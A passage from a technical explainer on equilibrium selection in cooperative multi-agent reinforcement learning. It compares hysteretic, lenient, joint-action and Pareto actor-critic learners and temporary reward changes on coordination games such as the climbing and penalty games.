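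Convergence results leave a similar gap between the second claim and the others. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) notes that policy-gradient methods can converge near a stable equilibrium, but that this does not determine which equilibrium they reach.

The designer also needs the comparison groups to claim that the knowledge in the potential caused the outcome, because none of the four claims is about cause.

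### If the wrong equilibrium keeps winning

Sometimes no reasonable potential gets the team to the intended equilibrium. The designer can then change the learner or the game, at a cost:

| Remedy | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Hysteretic learning | Accurate values when outcomes are random |
| Lenient learning | Simplicity, since the leniency has to fade at the right time |
| Joint-action learning | Independence, and scale as the number of agents grows |
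| Pareto actor-critic | The same, and any use in games where the agents want different outcomes |
| Openly changing the game | The guarantee that the equilibria stay the same |

In the climbing game, agents drift towards safe but inferior joint policies. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this drift relative overgeneralisation. Hysteretic and lenient learning both address it by giving less weight to bad results, on the assumption that a partner was exploring.

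A hysteretic learner has two learning rates, α for raising an estimate and a smaller β for lowering it. The effect on the coordination game is easy to calculate. Suppose agent 1's partner matches with probability p, and let b = β/α. With small learning rates, agent 1's estimate Q for going to s2 settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

p(10 − Q) = b(1 − p)(Q + 10).

Q exceeds the safe payoff of 9 when p > 19b/(1 + 19b). With b = 1 this is the usual threshold of 95%, and with b = 0.1 it falls to about 66%.

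A hysteretic learner can't tell a partner's mistakes from bad luck, though. If s2 paid 10 or −10 with equal probability, its true value would be 0, but a learner with b = 0.1 would value it at about 8.2. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that misleading random rewards still lead hysteretic learners to poor policies. *SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) rates the method more favourably in random games but finds it vulnerable to other agents' exploration.

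Lenient learning avoids a permanent bias by becoming less forgiving with experience. In the version that *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, each action has a temperature T in each situation, and the agent ignores a downward update with probability

1 − e^(−KT),

where K is a constant. If KT starts at 3, the agent ignores 95% of downward updates at first. If each update then multiplies T by 0.99, this falls to 50% after about 146 updates and 2% after 500. By then the agent is learning ordinary averages and faces the 95% threshold again, so exploration has to fade before the leniency does.

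Combining either method with shaping requires care. A fixed potential still has the same effect as a different starting table, but a hysteretic learner lowers its estimates slowly, so the effect of an exaggerated potential lasts about α/β times as long. Distributed Q-learning, the extreme case where β = 0, never lowers an estimate. *SCC-rFMQ* notes that it finds the best joint policy in deterministic cooperative games but may fail in random ones. With Devlin and Kudenko's misleading potential, it could fail in a deterministic game too, because the value of 15 at s5 would never come down and the agents would keep mismatching. Potentials that change at random are also risky, because these learners give more weight to lucky draws than to unlucky ones.

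Joint-action learners can avoid relative overgeneralisation, but they must observe one another and estimate a value for every combination of actions. With five actions each, two agents have 25 combinations and ten agents have 9,765,625. Joint-action learners can also fail to coordinate when several equilibria are equally good. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tested Friends-QL, a joint-action method in which each agent assumes that the others will do their part in the best outcome. Friends-QL solved the climbing game, but in a penalty game with two best equilibria, the agents sometimes aimed for different ones and lost 100. A shared rule for breaking ties would prevent this.

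Pareto actor-critic makes the same optimistic assumption while training separate policies that later act without seeing the other agents' actions. In a stag hunt where each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 3 for defecting against a cooperator, each agent compares only those two rewards, however unreliable its partner currently is. The assumption makes sense only in no-conflict games, where the same outcomes are best for every agent. Over five runs per task, this was the only method tested that reached the best equilibrium in the two-agent and three-agent climbing games and the penalty game. It also did best in a box-pushing task, but its returns were negative for the first half of training because it kept trying joint actions that failed. That could rule it out where mistakes during training have serious consequences. A version that needs less compute, because it models only pairs of agents,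 handled seven and nine agents but settled on a worse equilibrium in the three-agent climbing game.

Shcherbinin and colleagues study a less restrictive approach, in which each agent's policy gradient includes a correction for its influence on how the others learn. They prove that this raises the chance of entering the region from which learning leads to a chosen equilibrium, but only if the correction points in a suitable direction near that region.

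The remaining option is to change the rewards and state that the game has changed. If the designer decides what counts as success, this may be the simplest solution. If the change is permanent, the equilibria and best-response tests should be those of the altered game. A temporary change can keep the original game as the final goal. Shi and colleagues first train a team with a reduced penalty for failed coordination, then restore the full penalty. They accept the result only if its return on the original task is substantially higher than that of a team trained on that task from the start. Otherwise they repeat both phases with an initial penalty closer to the original. The burn-in phase in *A potentialization algorithm for games with applications to multi-agent learning* is also temporary, but the method doesn't yet cover games with several states. With either method, the best-response test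 should use the policies from the end of the last phase, because a team may leave the intended equilibrium once the original rewards return.
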